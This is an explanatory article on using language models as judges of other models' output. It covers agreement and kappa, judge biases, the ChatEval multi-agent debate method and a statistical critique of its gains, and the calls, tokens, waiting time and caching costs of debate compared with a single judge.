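# Multi-agent LLM evaluation: what debate among judges costs, what it gains, and why it is hard to run in production

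## How a language model is used as a judge, and how judges are scored

Large language models (LLMs) write text in reply to a request, and somebody has to decide whether the text is good. People can do this, but they are slow. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers picked the better of two answers. Each comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when a single model had written both. Older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, are quick, but *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) points out that they often track human opinion poorly on open-ended tasks.

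Since 2023, many developers have used one language model to evaluate the output of another. They prompt this model, called an LLM judge, to score an output or choose the better of two. Its final score or choice is the verdict. Each request to the model is a call, and providers bill calls by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word.

### What a judge reads and returns

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and gave it its first systematic test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In one of their examples, two assistants answered a question about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds, then a follow-up asking for three ways this affects daily life. Assistant A repeated that the money supply goes up, while Assistant B discussed interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, GPT-4, received the questions and both sets of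 answers. It returned a short explanation (A was repetitive and gave no clear examples, B was relevant and accurate) and chose B.

The mechanics have changed little since. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) show each judge a user's request and two responses, without the names of the systems that wrote them. The judge must give a brief justification and end with a line that reads A, B or tie. An ordinary program then reads the verdict from that line. This step rarely fails with current models. In their study, the program could not read the verdict in at most four of each judge's 10,000 responses.

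In pairwise comparison, the judge chooses between two answers. The main alternative is to show the judge one answer and ask for a score, say out of ten. Scoring scales better because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise choices do when the judge model changes. Either format can include a reference solution in the prompt, which helps most where the judge might otherwise accept a confident wrong answer, as in mathematics.

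In pairwise comparison, a judge may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. The cautious remedy in Zheng and colleagues is to call the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Any other result is a tie. This doubles the number of calls, so each of Han and Kim's judges needed 8,000 calls for 4,000 comparisons, not counting repeats. Another remedy is to make one call per pair and choose the order at random. The preference for a position then cancels out over a large set of pairs, but it may still make any single verdict wrong.

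### Human agreement and kappa

The usual test of a judge measures human agreement, the share of its verdicts that match the labels people have already given the same items. In the best-known early result, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human experts on 85% of comparisons.

That agreement figure excludes ties, so random guessing would have scored 50%. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement was 66%, against 33% for random guessing. When most labels are the same, a judge can score much higher without distinguishing good replies from bad. If people rate 90 of 100 replies acceptable, a judge that approves every reply has 90% agreement with them.

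Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that was observed, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here is a small case with 100 pairs of answers:

| | Judge chose A | Judge chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human chose A | 55 | 5 | 60 |
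| Human chose B | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge and the human agree on 55 + 25 = 80 of the 100 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.80. If the judge had assigned its 70 As and 30 Bs at random, the two would be expected to agree on A in 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 of cases and on B in 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, for a total of 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. The judge that approved every reply has a kappa of 0.

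Kappa also depends heavily on the items being judged, so a judge's kappa means little without knowing what those items were. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on several sets of labelled comparisons. On MT-Bench, where the labels are expert preferences between chatbot answers, every judge's kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same judges' kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88.

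On MT-Bench, the strongest judge matched the human label 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it. If the three labels were used equally often, chance agreement would be one third, and an 85% match rate would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which the match rate leaves out. Comparing two published judges therefore requires checking how each study treated ties.

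### Random and systematic error

A judge can be wrong in two quite different ways, and extra calls help with only one of them.

Random error is the part of a judge's error that varies when the same judge repeats the same task under the same settings. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a test in which two judges, each fixed to a single model version, were given identical prompts ten times with temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. Some verdicts still changed between runs, but the same candidate model won overall in all ten because the changes roughly cancelled out. The candidates clearly differed in strength, which made a consistent winner more likely.

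Systematic error shifts scores in the same direction every time, so averaging more of them does not remove it. The expected squared error of an average over *n* independent scores is the squared bias plus the squared scatter divided by *n*. If a judge scores answers half a point too high on average, with random scatter of one point, the expected squared error of one score is 0.25 + 1, a typical error of about 1.1 points. For an average of 25 scores it is 0.25 + 0.04, a typical error of about 0.54 points, and nearly all of that is bias.

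Both patterns appear in Han and Kim, who compared judges with a large number of human votes on 23 pairs of systems. Single verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with single human votes (kappas of 0.27 and 0.30). With 25 verdicts per pair, however, each judge reliably picked the system that humans favored overall on 22 of the 23 pairs. GPT-6 Luna failed to do so on 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts.

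A judge that gives the same verdict every time may be consistently wrong. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself across repeated runs. It also had the worst position bias of the 21 judges. It chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

Three systematic errors come up again and again.

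**Position bias** is the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. To separate it from random flips, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each prompt twice unchanged and once with the answers swapped, and measured how many more verdicts changed after the swap than after repetition. The difference was 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two models of the 2024 generation, and at most 6 for five LLM judges of 2026. Not every model in use has improved this much, and the bias also depends on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026), which looks at judges of text summaries, found 908 cases in which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's choice. In 794 of them, the model picked whichever summary came second in both orders. On MT-Bench, the same model showed only a slight position bias in tests by Norman and colleagues.

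**Length bias** used to mean a preference for long answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time. Recent judges seem to penalize padding instead. All five 2026 LLM judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues did so, strongly enough to prefer the worse answer when the better one was padded. Across ordinary answers, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, so length bias may now be limited to obviously padded text.

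**Preference for the judge's own model family** is harder to measure, because a model's own answers may really be better. Comparing judges with human voters partly solves this problem. Three of the five judges in Han and Kim favoured systems from their own provider more than the voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked its provider's systems down, and GPT-6 Luna, made by OpenAI, strongly favoured Anthropic's. A team that uses one company's model to compare that company's products with a rival's may therefore get biased results, but it can't assume which company the bias favours.

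Swapping the order deals with position bias alone. Length bias and family preference survive it.

### People disagree too

The human experts in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed with one another on only 81% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included, so 85% agreement does not mean the judge was wrong 15% of the time. Even a judge that always matched one expert would sometimes disagree with another. When the experts were shown GPT-4's reasoning on items where GPT-4 had chosen differently, they found the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

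Feng and colleagues add that people miss subtle errors in long answers and favour answers that fit their own false beliefs. The ceiling for a judge is therefore below 100%, by an amount that varies a good deal. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimates this ceiling for two datasets. On PandaLM, a broad collection of pairwise comparisons, human annotators reached a kappa of 0.92 and the best judge 0.75, which leaves room for improvement. On a set of graded answers to technical questions, humans reached 0.56 and the best judge 0.62. A judge can score higher than people because any one annotator is noisy, and the judge may be closer to the common view than a typical annotator is.

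The problem is worst when the label is a single vote from a stranger. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the response they prefer. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged 1,460 of these contests. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The twelve may share a bias, or many of the votes may be close to arbitrary. Han and Kim's own data suggest that the votes account for a substantial part of the disagreement. Three of their judges often disagreed with the same individual vote, but when Han and Kim pooled the votes for each pair of systems, the three shared only one wrong conclusion out of 23.

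### What a call costs, and what judges are for

Providers charge for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output), and output tokens cost more. In April 2026, list prices for the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' paper ranged from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens. If a judge costs $3 per million input tokens and five times that for output, a verdict with a 1,500-token prompt and a 300-token explanation costs 0.9 cents, split equally between input and output. Running the judge twice, to show the answers in both orders, raises the cost to 1.8 cents.

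Whether reading or writing costs more therefore depends on how much the judge has to write. Norman and colleagues left out output prices because their judges gave short verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues asked for explanations, which ran to 90 to 540 tokens, and found that writing them accounted for most of the cost and waiting time. Their 2026 LLM judges made one call per verdict, cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand verdicts, and took roughly three to six seconds for each. At those prices, judging a million replies a day would cost $310 to $7,280 a day.

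Only some uses of a judge require a verdict on every reply. Many teams run a judge offline, over a fixed set of questions, to compare two models or two versions of a prompt. Some release a new version only if the judge scores it at least as high as the old one. A judge can also monitor live traffic by reading a sample of real conversations afterward to catch a fall in quality. It can block bad replies before they reach the user, but then the user has to wait for the verdict as well as the reply. A judge can also supply the reward in training, where the model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including anything it scores highly by mistake.

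These uses depend to very different degrees on a single verdict. An offline comparison averages over hundreds of items, which cancels much of the random error, but a decision to block a reply depends on one verdict about one item. Proposed ways to make that verdict more reliable range from asking the same judge again to having several judges in different roles discuss the answer before they vote, as in ChatEval (2023). All of them require more calls, so designers have to decide when a more reliable verdict justifies making several times as many.

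## ChatEval: judging by debate among agents with different roles

Researchers who need reliable human ratings of a text usually ask several people, because one person's view may be biased or erratic. In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that machine evaluation should also use several judges. Several agents (copies of a model, each with its own instructions) can attend to different things and respond to one another's objections, and so catch what a single LLM judge would miss. Other researchers had already found in 2023 that language models gave more factual answers, and did better at arithmetic and translation, when several of them debated.

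The comparison with human practice supports using several annotators more directly than it supports having them discuss. Chan and colleagues test ChatEval against human labels from three people who worked independently and then counted votes. ChatEval therefore depends on two claims, that several agents with different roles judge better than one and that they judge better when they discuss than when they only vote.

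### How a debate runs

Every agent in ChatEval receives the same prompt template, filled in with the agent's name, its role prompt and the discussion so far. The template contains the user's question, the two answers (labelled Assistant 1 and Assistant 2), and an instruction to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail and to score each answer out of ten. It also includes a note that other referees have the same task and an instruction to discuss the answers with them before making a final judgment.

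Chan and colleagues wrote five role prompts: General Public, Critic, News Author, Psychologist and Scientist. General Public has to choose the better answer first. Critic checks for fluent writing, questions the other referees' judgments and offers an alternative if the two answers seem equally good. News Author checks for consistency with the original article.

*Large Language Models are Diverse Role-Players for Summarization Evaluation* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first three roles for judging summaries of news stories, but most of ChatEval's tasks have no original article. ChatEval still describes the General Public as "interested in the story and looking for updates on the investigation", even when the question is about time management. These roles are very unlikely to have helped by supplying relevant expertise. More probably, their different wording leads copies of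 one model to different first opinions.

Wu and colleagues' original design used roles without having them talk to each other. One call asked the model to vote as seven different readers, three fixed and four invented to suit the article, and a program combined the votes. Across three sets of news summaries, the results had an average correlation of 0.761 with human preferences, compared with 0.636 for a plain prompt to the same model. So roles can help without conversation, at least where they fit the task.

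ChatEval adds the conversation, and Chan and colleagues tried three ways of passing messages.

In **one-by-one** debate, the agents speak in a fixed order, and each reads what the others have already written. With two agents and two turns each, General Public might speak first, after reading only the question and the answers. Critic reads that opinion and replies, General Public responds, and Critic speaks last. The first message may influence all the later ones.

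In **simultaneous talk**, all the agents write at once from the same history. A program then adds the new messages to every agent's history. Speaking order no longer matters, but no agent sees another's first opinion until the second turn.

**Simultaneous talk with a summariser** works like simultaneous talk, except that an extra model summarises the messages at the end of each round, and the summary replaces the full history. This keeps prompts short as the discussion grows, but in later rounds the agents don't see any argument the summary omits.

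The agents do not have to reach a consensus. The code's instructions, reproduced on the *ChatEval* page of the software index Ecosyste.ms, require each agent to write an explanation and then two scores in the last round. They include the reminder that "you are not required to output the same value as other referees". A program takes the majority vote if the agents name a winner, or the average if they give scores.

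With only two agents, the choice between averaging scores and taking a majority vote can decide the verdict. In the sample output that comes with the code, the agents score two answers to a question about what influences consumer behaviour. General Public gives Assistant 1 an 8 and Assistant 2 a 9, while Critic gives both an 8. Assistant 2 wins on average, 8.5 to 8, but a vote would produce no majority, because one agent prefers Assistant 2 and the other has a tie. The sample also suggests that the agents may not be very independent, since their explanations open with the same sentence and then make much the same points.

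### A debate about stress advice

In the published example of a debate, three agents called Alice, Bob and Carol judge two answers to a question about the most effective ways to deal with stress. Assistant 1 offers seven brief tips. Assistant 2 offers eight, which are nearly the same, and explains most of them at greater length. The first version of *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has the fullest transcript.

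Alice first leans towards Assistant 2, whose answer is slightly more detailed and mentions techniques such as aromatherapy and massage. Bob agrees but points out that Assistant 1's answer is more concise, and asks whether the extra detail makes an answer more helpful. Carol replies that this depends on whether the reader prefers brevity or detail, and calls the two answers equally valuable.

In the second round, Alice still leans towards Assistant 2 because more detail would help someone who wants a variety of strategies. Bob replies that an overwhelmed person might prefer quick, simple advice, and that neither answer is definitely better. Carol agrees with Bob. The final verdict is a tie, which matches the human label.

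Chan and colleagues compare this to human discussion, in which one participant takes a position, another proposes an alternative, the first holds out for a while, and the group moves towards agreement. The debate seems to have changed the outcome. Alice spoke first, with no discussion to read, much like a single judge, and preferred Assistant 2.

But none of the agents found an error or noticed anything the others had missed. They went from slightly preferring one answer to saying that the better answer depends on the reader, which is true of almost any two competent answers. If discussion generally moves verdicts towards a tie, it will help when people also saw a tie and do harm when they saw a small but real difference. We can't tell from one example which case is more common.

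### Agreement with people on 80 questions

The first of two experiments uses 80 open-ended questions on subjects from common sense to coding. Each comes with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. The human labels come from *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), also known as FairEval. Three of its authors independently marked each pair as a win, a tie or a loss, and the majority view became the label.

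Chan and colleagues ran the debate with two agents, who spoke one at a time for two turns. Within a debate, both agents were copies of the same model, either ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) or GPT-4, which are 2023 models far weaker than the judges available now. The single judge received the same prompt without a role or a discussion history. Both methods corrected for position bias, so the correction can't account for the difference between them.

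The version published at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, gives averages over five runs. It also includes a comparison, not in the first version, where agents with different roles judge separately and a program averages their results.

| Method | ChatGPT: human agreement | ChatGPT: kappa | GPT-4: human agreement | GPT-4: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 53.7% | 0.27 | 60.8% | 0.36 |
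| Different roles, no discussion | 55.5% | 0.29 | 61.5% | 0.38 |
| ChatEval debate | 60.0% | 0.30 | 63.8% | 0.40 |

The first version reported very similar results from single runs, in which agreement rose from 53.8% to 60.0% for ChatGPT and from 61.3% to 63.8% for GPT-4.

Separate roles gained less than two points with either model. Chan and colleagues conclude that the conversation itself is crucial. The agreement figures fit that conclusion, but ChatGPT's kappas are much closer together. If the debate had produced wins, ties and losses in the same proportions as the single judge, an agreement of 60.0% would have meant a kappa of about 0.37. The five-run average was 0.30, although a single run reported elsewhere in the paper reached 0.33. Kappa probably fell short of 0.37 because the debating agents gave the most common labels more often and so matched more of them by chance. Without a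 breakdown of the verdicts, we cannot tell whether those labels were ties.

The three human annotators matched the majority label on 68.8%, 70.0% and 76.3% of the questions, so even the GPT-4 debate matched it less often than any of them did. This comparison favours the humans because each annotator's vote helped decide the majority.

The annotators' scores also show how hard the questions were to label. Together they made 172 matches out of a possible 240. If exactly two of the three had agreed on every question, there would have been 160. So all three agreed on only 12 of the 80 questions, plus one more for each question on which they gave three different labels.

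Chan and colleagues also tried two small open models. Debate raised agreement from 45.0% to 52.3% for Vicuna-7B and from 37.5% to 40.0% for Llama2-Chat-7B. Llama's gain means little, because its kappa was only 0.05 even with debate.

### Scoring replies in a conversation

The second experiment uses Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversations on general topics. For each of 60 conversations, six systems had produced a reply, and people had rated the replies on several qualities. Chan and colleagues tested four of these: naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (how well the reply uses the background facts supplied). They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, to measure how closely the judges' scores followed the human ratings. The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

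These are the results for GPT-4:

| Quality | Single judge | Different roles, no discussion | ChatEval debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.630 |
| Coherence | 0.591 | 0.607 | 0.619 |
| Engagingness | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.765 |
| Groundedness | 0.774 | 0.781 | 0.722 |
| Average | 0.658 | 0.664 | 0.684 |

Naturalness accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Without it, the single judge would average 0.700 and the debate 0.702.

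Groundedness, the closest of the four qualities to a factual check, got worse. With ChatGPT, debate improved groundedness from 0.576 to 0.602 and made naturalness worse, from 0.474 to 0.441. The average barely changed, from 0.544 to 0.552. ChatGPT's results therefore don't support the explanation that the agents talked each other out of correct judgments. Since the two models' results changed in opposite directions, they are a poor guide to which qualities agents judge well by debating.

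Chan and colleagues report a gain of 16.3% on this dataset over *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), in which one model writes out its own evaluation steps and then scores each reply. With GPT-4, Liu and colleagues averaged 20 sampled scores for each reply and got an average correlation of 0.588, compared with ChatEval's 0.684. But ChatEval's single judge had already reached 0.658, so debate added only 0.026, or 4%. Almost three quarters of the advantage over G-Eval was therefore present without debate. With ChatGPT, the debate's 0.552 was lower than the 0.585 that Liu and colleagues got from another GPT-3.5 model.

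ChatEval also claims a 10.0% gain over G-Eval on Kendall's tau, another measure of how well two rankings agree. This comparison may mix two different statistics. The caption of the relevant table in G-Eval mentions Kendall's tau, but the column is headed *r* and the text describes Pearson correlation.

### Roles, turns and ways of talking

Chan and colleagues then changed parts of the design to see which of them mattered, mostly using ChatGPT on the same 80 questions.

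The most informative test gave both agents the same role, "an Annotator", and kept the two turns of discussion. Agreement fell from 60.0% to 53.8%, the same as the single judge's, and kappa was 0.25, compared with 0.27 for the single judge. The extra calls and text therefore did not improve agreement on their own. Separate roles without discussion had also gained little, so the benefit seems to require both discussion and different roles. Two copies of a model with the same instructions may start with nearly the same opinion and so have little to discuss.

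Chan and colleagues also tested teams of specialists. One agent on the coding team, for example, played Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python. The coding, writing and knowledge teams each did at least as well as the other teams on questions in their own field. However, the 80 questions cover nine categories, or about nine questions each, so a single question can move a team's score in a category by about 11 percentage points.

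In the first version of the paper, agreement rose with the number of roles to a peak of 62.5% at three and four, then fell with five. More turns brought no clear improvement. Chan and colleagues suggest that the growing history makes it harder for the model to reason. The summariser keeps the history short, and its results improved most steadily as the debates grew larger, which would fit that explanation.

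In the first version of the ChatEval paper, one-by-one discussion seemed clearly better than the other two methods of message passing, with 60% agreement against 55% for each. In a later version, after trying more combinations of roles and turns, Chan and colleagues found that all three methods peaked between 60.0% and 62.5%.

The first version also contains two different results, 60.0% and 62.5%, for what appears to be the same set-up of three agents speaking one by one for two turns. The difference is two questions, as large as GPT-4's entire gain from debate. Trying many settings on the same 80 questions will also make the best one look better than it is, so a fair estimate would need new questions.

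### How much 80 questions can show

The scores from the single runs in the first version can be converted into numbers of questions. With ChatGPT, the single judge matched the label on 43 of the 80 questions and the debate on 48, a gain of five. With GPT-4, the counts were 49 and 51, a gain of two.

Because both methods judged the same questions, an exact McNemar test is a natural way to compare them. It uses only the questions that exactly one method got right. If debate made no real difference, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either method. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%.

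The published totals do not reveal how the two methods' errors overlapped, but they do fix the best possible case. For ChatGPT, it is that debate corrected five verdicts and spoiled none. Five coin tosses all land the same way with probability

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

which is above 5%. Any other overlap gives a weaker result. If debate corrected six verdicts and spoiled one, p is 0.125. If it corrected 15 and spoiled ten, p is 0.42. For GPT-4, the best case is two corrected and none spoiled:

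p = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5

So neither gain can be statistically significant at the 5% level, however the errors overlap. A one-sided test, which checks only whether debate helps, would lower ChatGPT's smallest possible p-value to 0.031. But if debate turned even one correct verdict wrong, the p-value would be above 0.05 again.

The five runs in the later version don't solve this problem, because they repeat the same 80 questions. Each method's results vary little between runs, with standard deviations of about one percentage point, so ChatEval probably does beat the single judge on these questions. It is uncertain whether it would do so on others. Even for one method alone, 60.0% agreement on 80 questions is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 71%.

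If debate changes whether the verdict is right on one question in five, a test would need about 400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as ChatGPT's. It would need about 2,500 to have the same chance of detecting a gain as small as GPT-4's.

Debate may still have an effect. All four models improved with it, and the test with identical roles suggests a plausible reason. But the four results come from the same questions and labels, so they are much weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be.

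A simpler method from Wang and colleagues did almost as well. They asked one judge to explain its assessment before giving scores, took three samples with the answers in each order, and averaged all six. On the same 80 questions, agreement was 58.8% (47 questions) for ChatGPT and 62.5% (50 questions) for GPT-4, in each case one question fewer than with debate. Kappa was slightly higher than debate's for ChatGPT (0.31 against 0.30) and slightly lower for GPT-4 (0.37 against 0.40). With GPT-4, repeated sampling cost about half as much as debate. The prompts differed, so this isn't a clean test of discussion against sampling, but a difference of one question is no reason to prefer debate.

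In Wang and colleagues' tests, agreement was 44.4% when ChatGPT gave its scores before explaining them and 52.6% when it explained first. Taking six samples with the answers in one order raised agreement to 55.6%, and splitting the six between both orders raised it to 58.8%. Of these changes, putting the explanation first improved agreement most, by about eight percentage points. That is more than ChatGPT gained from debate, and it required no extra calls.

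## What one debated verdict costs in calls, tokens and waiting time

A debate costs more than a single judge because it makes more calls and the later calls have longer inputs. If N agents speak T times each, one debate takes NT calls. Running it in both orders to correct for position bias doubles this to 2NT. Chan and colleagues used two agents and two turns for their main results, or eight calls. A debate like the one about stress advice, with three agents and two turns, takes twelve. A single judge run in both orders takes two.

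### How the reading adds up

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so every call has to contain all the text the agent needs. In one-by-one debate, that means the prompt and every message so far. If the prompt has P tokens and each message has m, the totals for one answer order are

input = NT·P + m·NT(NT − 1)/2

output = NT·m

The second part of the input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, because each message is included in the input for every later turn.

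Suppose the prompt has 1,500 tokens, each message has 250, and three agents speak twice. Each turn's input includes the prompt and all earlier messages, so the six turns use 1,500, 1,750, 2,000, 2,250, 2,500 and 2,750 input tokens, or 12,750 in all. Running the debate in both answer orders takes 25,500 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. A single judge given the same prompt in both orders, writing explanations of the same length, uses 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

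In a debate this short, most of the input is the prompt, which the agents read twelve times. Earlier messages account for 7,500 of the 25,500 input tokens, and they would equal the prompt's total at 13 turns per order. If the three agents each spoke four times in each order instead of twice, the number of calls would double to 24, but the input would increase by a factor of 2.7, to 69,000 tokens.

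These figures assume that every agent reads every earlier message. The one-by-one algorithm printed in Chan and colleagues' paper instead passes each message only to agents later in the speaking order, so Alice, who speaks first, would never see a reply. But in the stress debate she answers points that Bob and Carol made, and the paper also describes each agent as reading what the others said before. If the printed algorithm were right, the worked example would need about 8% less input, which makes little difference to the comparison.

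Dividing the cost of the debate by the cost of the single judge gives a ratio that doesn't depend on how expensive the model is. If an output token costs r times as much as an input token,

cost ratio = NT + m·NT(NT − 1) / (2(P + r·m))

The first term is the work of the extra calls, and the second is the added cost of rereading. When r is 5, as it is for most of the models priced below, the worked example gives 6 + 1.4, or about 7.4. Shorter messages bring the ratio down towards 6, and very long ones raise it towards 9, so for three agents and two turns, a wrong guess about message length can't change the ratio much. For ChatEval's main set-up, which has two agents, the ratio is about 4.5.

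### The bill at current prices

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens until a price cut at the end of July 2026, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on the company's developer forum. At those prices the debated verdict costs

25,500 × $2.50/1,000,000 + 3,000 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.109

and the single judge's verdict costs $0.015. Both are small sums. At 100,000 verdicts a day they become $10,875 and $1,500, a difference of about $3.4 million a year.

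The table repeats the calculation with recent list prices. The prices for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus come from Anthropic's *Pricing* page, those for Fable from its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, and those for GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI's price list for developers.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Single judge, 100,000 verdicts | Debate, 100,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $55 | $405 |
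| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $550 | $4,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $1,100 | $8,100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $2,200 | $16,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $4,400 | $32,400 |

The value of the extra spending depends on how many verdicts the debate corrects. In ChatEval's single runs with GPT-4, the two-agent debate matched the human label 2.5 percentage points more often than the single judge did. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, that debate would cost about 3.9 cents more per verdict. If Sonnet 5.5 showed the same gain, each additional match with the human label would cost $1.56. With ChatGPT's gain of 6.2 points, it would cost about 63 cents. Both gains are too uncertain for either figure to be used in a budget, but a team can divide its own extra cost per verdict by the gain it measures on its own labelled items.

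A debate among copies of a cheap model also costs about as much as one verdict from a far more expensive model. A day of debate with Haiku 4.5 costs $4,050. A team could instead use Opus 5.5 as a single judge and save $1,850, or use Fable 5.2 for slightly more than the debate costs. The more expensive model may not be the better judge, so this needs a test, but some evidence from other tasks suggests it would be the better purchase. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) studied majority voting and self-refinement, in which a model revises its own answer, and found that the small gains from these methods rarely justified their cost. It also found that improvements in the models themselves had done the most to make correct answers cheaper.

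### Waiting time depends on who has to wait for whom

The number of calls is a poor guide to how long a verdict takes, because some calls can run at the same time. The two answer orders can always run in parallel. In one-by-one debate, though, each agent must wait for the previous one to finish, so three agents with two turns each need six steps in a row. In simultaneous talk, all three agents write at once in each round, so two rounds take two steps. A panel of judges who vote without talking needs only one step.

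Simultaneous talk also reads a little less, since agents don't see messages from their own round. Its input per answer order is NT·P + m·N²·T(T − 1)/2, or 11,250 tokens here instead of 12,750. These are the totals for both orders, at Sonnet 5.5's prices:

| Method | Steps in a row | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 1 | 2 | 3,000 | 500 | $0.011 |
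| Panel of three, no discussion | 1 | 6 | 9,000 | 1,500 | $0.033 |
| Simultaneous talk, three agents, two turns | 2 | 12 | 22,500 | 3,000 | $0.075 |
| One-by-one debate, three agents, two turns | 6 | 12 | 25,500 | 3,000 | $0.081 |

If each turn takes the three to six seconds that Lukassen and colleagues measured for a single verdict, a debate takes 18 to 36 seconds when the agents speak one by one and 6 to 12 when they speak simultaneously. ChatEval's summariser adds another call after each round, which the agents have to wait for.

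Whether judges speak one by one or simultaneously therefore affects waiting time much more than cost. One-by-one debate did better in Chan and colleagues' first comparison, but only by four questions out of 80, so a team that needs faster verdicts has reason to test simultaneous debate on its own items before ruling it out.

Models that reason at length before they reply make the wait much longer. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a delay of 108 seconds before the first token for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Six turns with that delay would take nearly 11 minutes, not counting the time to write the messages. That would be fine for an overnight comparison but too long for a user waiting for a reply that a judge has to approve.

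Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. At best, six fast turns take as long as 2.4 ordinary ones, so the debate would still be slower than a single judge at normal speed and would cost almost 15 times as much.

Average call times also understate the delays in a debate. If one call in 20 is unusually slow, independently of the others, a single judge making two calls has about a 10% chance of hitting at least one slow call, and a debate with twelve calls has a 46% chance. In simultaneous talk, one slow agent holds up everyone else in its round.

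### What caching saves

Much of a debate's input repeats text that the provider processed in an earlier call. With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less for it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. On most of its models, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, and a tenth of the normal price each time a call reuses it.

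ChatEval's prompt order happens to suit prompt caching well. The question, answers and shared instructions come first, then the discussion so far, then the role prompt and the agent's name. Each speaker's prompt therefore starts with the same text as the previous speaker's. If a developer moved the role to the top, as is common, different agents' prompts would differ from the first line onward, and each agent could reuse only cached text from its own earlier turns.

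With Sonnet 5.5, and provided that the prompt is long enough for the provider to cache, the one-by-one debate would store 5,500 tokens and reuse 20,000:

| Part of the bill | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.051 | $0.018 |
| Output | $0.030 | $0.030 |
| Total | $0.081 | $0.048 |

That is a saving of 41%, which brings the debate's cost down from 7.4 to 4.3 times that of a single judge. The single judge saves almost nothing because it reads each version of the prompt only once.

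Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had cut the price of reused text by 75% with the release of Fable 5.1, without changing the base price. On Fable 5.2, reused text now costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price. This lowers the cost of a debate only to about 4.1 times that of a single judge. The ratio would still be 4 if reused text were free, because the agents write six times as much as a single judge and caching doesn't lower the price of output.

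Caching can also add waiting time, because a call can reuse text only after an earlier call has stored it. If three agents start at the same moment, none of them can reuse the prompt from another's call. To avoid this, the developer has to delay two of them or store the prompt beforehand.

### Batches and patience

Providers give another discount to customers who can wait. Anthropic charges half price for both input and output when requests are sent as a batch, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page confirms the same discount. PE Collective's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026) recommends batches for grading, among other uses, and puts the usual wait at one to twelve hours, with results due within 24.

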